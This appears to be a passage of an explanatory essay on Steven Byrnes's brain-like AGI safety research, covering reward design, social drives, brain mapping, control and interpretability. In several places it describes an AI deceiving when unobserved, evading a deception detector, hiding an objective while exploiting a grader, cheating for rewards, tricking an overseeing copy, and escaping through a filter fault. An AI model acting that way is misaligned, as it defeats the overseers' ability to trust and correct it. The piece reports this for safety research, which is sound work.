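Lying gives the AGI a net gain. Programmers could raise the penalty to 200 units, which would make the total −1, but the AGI could then bring the total up to 0.8 by hiding its lies well enough to cut the chance of getting caught to 0.1%. If programmers instead kept the original penalty and also subtracted 2 units whenever the AGI intended to deceive someone, the total would be −1.5, and better hiding could raise it only to −1.

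The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write the code that detects the intention. The AGI would have learned its own concepts, so programmers couldn't look up "deceive" in a list. It might also learn to mislead people by thinking in ways that the detector missed, and the reward would reinforce this.

Researchers can study part of this problem now. They can put simple agents in a game where cheating is sometimes visible and sometimes not, and see which reward functions produce agents that cheat only when nobody can tell. A reward function that fails this test probably isn't worth trying on more capable agents. Passing is weaker evidence, because a more capable agent might find a loophole that the simple ones missed.

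### How the brain might produce compassion

Most people sometimes care about others even when they gain nothing from it, so at least one kind of reward function seems able to produce such concern. Byrnes wants to find out how, which requires explaining how the Steering Subsystem could reward someone for being kind to a friend when it has no concept of a friend.

He thinks the process starts with simple cues. According to Asterisk, a brainstem region called the superior colliculus can detect faces, movement and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. Thought Assessors trained on these signals could eventually respond when someone merely thinks about a friend in another city.

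Suppose a man hears that his friend has broken her leg. On Byrnes's account, imagining her pain gives him a faint version of it. His Steering Subsystem receives signals that he is thinking about someone he likes and feeling a trace of pain, and it generates a negative reward. A plan to visit her now seems attractive because he expects it to bring relief. If he hated her, the same trace of pain might produce a positive reward instead. Byrnes also proposes a related drive that rewards people when they think that someone they like or admire approves of them, which he suspects is a major reason people follow social norms.

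Some evidence suggests that a computer could learn complex ideas from such simple beginnings. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman described a model that starts with an innate ability to detect one object making another move. The model uses these events to learn what hands look like. Using a face detector, it then learns to tell where people are looking, since people often look at their hands. It learns nothing about compassion, but programmers could try similar methods with other cues.

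The theory is still a sketch, so programmers who copied it today would have to guess at important parts, and a wrong guess might produce an AGI that enjoyed other people's pain.

### Mapping the Steering Subsystem

Marblestone thinks testing the theory without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition." To make a detailed map, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. In April 2025, an American project called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large.

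MICrONS mapped part of the visual cortex, which Byrnes would prefer people to map later. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would reveal more about what the mouse wants and less about how it learns. But the same microscopes and software work on both, so paying to improve them also makes it cheaper to map the cortex.

A map would at least let researchers test Byrnes's theory without building an AGI. He predicts, for example, that most Thought Assessors are in and around the striatum. If the wiring there couldn't carry the signals his theory needs, he would have to change the theory.

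The main difficulty is working out what a brain does from its wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986, but they still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour. Researchers would also have to record which cells are active and switch some of them on and off, as laboratories studying loneliness and mating in mice have done. They can't do most of these experiments on people, whose social drives matter most here.

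### An AGI with human-like social instincts

Byrnes describes two broad ways to use what researchers learn. One is the social-instinct route, in which the builders give an AGI drives modelled on compassion and the wish for approval, let it grow up in a suitable environment, and hope it becomes a decent person. Like parents, they don't choose its goals in detail. They trust the AGI because they know what kind of process produced its motives.

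In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs with good motives probably can too. If people can't, he says, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds.

This is a good argument that the route could work, but people have mostly behaved decently under conditions that an AGI wouldn't share. No human ruler could make a million copies of himself or live for a thousand years. Human social instincts also don't guarantee decent behavior, since Stalin had many, if not all, of them.

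Builders would presumably want to leave out envy and the enjoyment of revenge. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to do this without damaging the drives they want to keep. For example, the wish for approval, which can lead people to keep promises, may be closely related to the wish for status, which can lead them to start wars. An AGI might also direct its sympathy mainly towards other AGIs, especially if it spent most of its early life with them.

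### An AGI under close control

On the controlled route, the builders decide what the AGI should want, such as doing what its supervisor asks, and try to make it want that. The 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* keeps a similar distinction between setting an AGI's desires directly and basing its reward function on human social instincts.

Byrnes described a crude version of the direct method in 2023. Programmers would first let the AGI learn about the world. They would then find the pattern of activity that appears when it thinks about people flourishing, and edit the critic so that this pattern counted as very good. They could also add predictors that warned of deception, and make the AGI stop and ask for advice when it had an unusual idea.

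A supervisor might instead grade the AGI's thoughts one at a time, but the AGI would think far too quickly for her to keep up. Byrnes also says that grading its thoughts would be like trying to judge how Magnus Carlsen was doing in a chess game by looking at all the connections in his brain. A reader pointed out that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem doesn't understand chess either, and that people could train an AGI's Thought Assessors to predict things that people do understand, such as whether a plan would damage the climate. Byrnes agreed and changed the passage.

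The main difficulty is keeping an AGI's motives the same while it learns. Byrnes compares the AGI to a newly elected president who wants to stay honest. She can give an accountant her bank passwords and ask him to report anything suspicious, but she can't decide today what she will want in three years. Programmers could keep an earlier copy of the AGI and let it veto changes to the later version. This might help, though the later version could trick the copy, or the copy could block a real improvement.

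| Work | Relies on unknown details? | Useful for other kinds of AGI? | Could it help dangerous builders? | An early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-function design | Only a few | Yes, if they learn from rewards | Yes, because better rewards also make better products | Simple agents cheat when nobody can see |
| Explaining social drives | Some | Partly | A little, if it also explains how brains learn | Experiments contradict the theory |
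| Mapping the Steering Subsystem | Hardly any, since brains already exist | Probably not LLMs | A little, mainly through better mapping tools | The predicted circuits aren't there |
| Social-instinct AGI | Many | Only those with similar drives | Yes, if the drives also make it more capable | Simulated agents are kind only to their own group |
| Controlled AGI | Many | Partly, since LLMs have learned concepts too | Yes, because controllable AGI is easier to sell | A small agent's goal changes as it learns |

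Reward-function design does best on these checks, and a few people with ordinary computers can start it. The two complete routes do worse because they depend on how the finished AGI works. They are still worth studying, mainly to find out which smaller problems need solving.

### Why reading an AGI's concepts isn't enough

Both routes would be much safer if programmers could see what an AGI was thinking. Interpretability research tries to work out what the learned numbers inside a trained model represent. Byrnes supports it as part of a plan, but he gives several reasons why it wouldn't make brain-like AGI safe by itself.

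Some concepts may be impossible to put into words, such as the thousands of habits a charming salesperson uses without noticing. Even if researchers could understand every concept, there would be too many to examine by hand. Suppose an AGI had a million, and each took ten minutes:

1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours

That is about 83 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. The AGI would also keep inventing concepts and changing its desires, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to inspect it again. Byrnes expects a company that did this to lose to a competitor that didn't. He adds that it hardly matters whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to interpret than an LLM, because these problems would remain either way.

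Interpretability researchers don't need to read everything in a model by hand, which is a good answer to the concern that there is too much to read. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic extracted tens of millions of features (roughly, concepts) from one of their models and used AI to help describe them.

The 2025 paper "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" tested whether people could find a hidden aim in an LLM. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to exploit flaws in the automatic grader that judged its answers, then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Interpretability wasn't the only reason the three teams succeeded, because they also learned a lot from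 the training data and knew to look for something worrying.

Constant learning also has a partial answer. "Persona Vectors" (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes how to turn a written description of a trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter people, into a measurement of activity inside an LLM. The measurement tracked how the trait changed during further training. Developers of a brain-like AGI might be able to monitor a few important traits continuously instead of stopping to interpret its whole mind. But Chen and colleagues worked with small LLMs, and a measurement might stop working if the AGI reorganised its concepts.

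Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability wouldn't reliably find a deceptive AI and that developers should use it as one of several defences. He and Byrnes therefore disagree less than it might seem. Better or cheaper interpretability tools can't help if a company refuses to use them, although a cheap check is easier to make compulsory.

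### How much carries over from LLMs

Far more people work on LLM safety than on the safety of brain-like AGI, so it would be convenient if their work applied to both. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that, by several measures, LLMs have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Byrnes would say that this trend is little help to him, because it depends on training a model to imitate people.

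Work that doesn't depend on how a model acquired its behavior should carry over to brain-like AGI much better. Secure test environments, monitoring, rules for reporting accidents and experience investigating them would be useful for almost any AGI. For example, a fault in an internet filter that engineers find while testing an LLM could also let a brain-like AGI escape.

Some safety methods used on LLMs would only partly carry over to brain-like AGI. Researchers could probably reuse the design of Marks's experiment by giving a small brain-like system a secret aim and asking other people to find it. But many developers now check an LLM by reading the reasoning it writes out in English before it answers, and this may work less well on a brain-like AGI, which might do most of its thinking without words.

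Results about reward, including some of the most worrying, should also carry over to brain-like AGI. Christiano said in his November 2026 lectures, published by 80,000 Hours, that LLMs increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. A brain-like AGI would probably depend on reward even more than an LLM does, so its builders should expect the same problem. In August 2026, Byrnes published a post linking four kinds of LLM misalignment to four ways of scoring a model during training.

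Safety work on brain-like AGI carries over less well to LLMs than the reverse. Marblestone points out that if LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. Someone who expects that outcome should prefer projects on reward, monitoring and security to mapping the hypothalamus.

### If AIs do the safety research

AI companies hope to hand over much of their safety research to AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists automated alignment research among the work of Google DeepMind's safety teams. In July 2025 Anthropic reported testing an AI agent on the model with the hidden aim. The agent discovered the aim in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined findings from many attempts. Newer systems would presumably do better.

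If AIs can soon do ten years of research in one, there is less reason for people to spend the next few years on work that a computer could do and check. Work that involves waiting is different. Suppose a safety programme needs four years of animal experiments and six years of thinking and programming, and AIs do the thinking and programming ten times as fast:

4 + 6 ÷ 10 = 4.6 years

If people had already finished the experiments, the rest of the work would take about seven months. Automation therefore makes it more urgent to start experiments on social drives, as long as biologists can't speed those up too. AIs would also speed up the search for the brain's learning algorithm, so there may be less time to use the results.

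People also have to judge whether the AIs' safety research is right. Christiano's warning about systems that cheat to get high scores also applies to systems that write safety papers. People can prepare to check this research by collecting problems with known answers, including some where an attractive solution is wrong, and by learning enough about the subject to recognise a bad argument.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. His new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected lines of research. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. Work on brain-like AGI safety can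 be justified similarly, as a backup that needs fairly few resources and prepares for a future most companies aren't planning for.

Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has warned about the risks of handing safety work to AIs. Apollo wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. Those reports would also help people decide which safety projects they still need to do themselves.

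### What Byrnes works on and what he leaves alone

Byrnes has changed his mind about which project to work on next. The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* calls reverse-engineering human social instincts his main project and reports a lot of progress on it. By the end of that year, he thought more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, so he spent 2025 trying to apply what he knew to alignment. In the 2025 edition, he says this work felt much slower and harder than his 2024 research.

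He ended 2025 with what he calls two sketchy plans and a better idea of how a reward function might produce an agent that isn't ruthless. In 2026 he wrote more about LLMs and reinforcement learning. He still has no complete plan for the builders of a brain-like AGI. The slow progress is discouraging, but it is also a reason to think that a few months of work just before AGI is built won't be enough to solve the problem.

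He avoids studying the details of the cortex's learning algorithm because doing so could speed up AGI. But the way an AGI's motives change over time may depend on exactly how it learns, so he could design a reward function that works well with the algorithm he imagines and badly with the real one.

Someone might also object that one physicist's restraint won't delay AGI much, because companies with more than a billion dollars are looking for better learning algorithms. But one more person working on motives makes a much larger difference, because so few people do it.

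A harder objection is that Byrnes's work on motives may also help the companies. He has published a detailed account of how the cortex, the striatum and the brainstem might work together, and an engineer could use it as a rough plan for a machine. He leaves out the part he thinks matters most, but he can't be sure he is withholding the right things. Anyone who joins him will face the same decision about each result and should make it before publishing.
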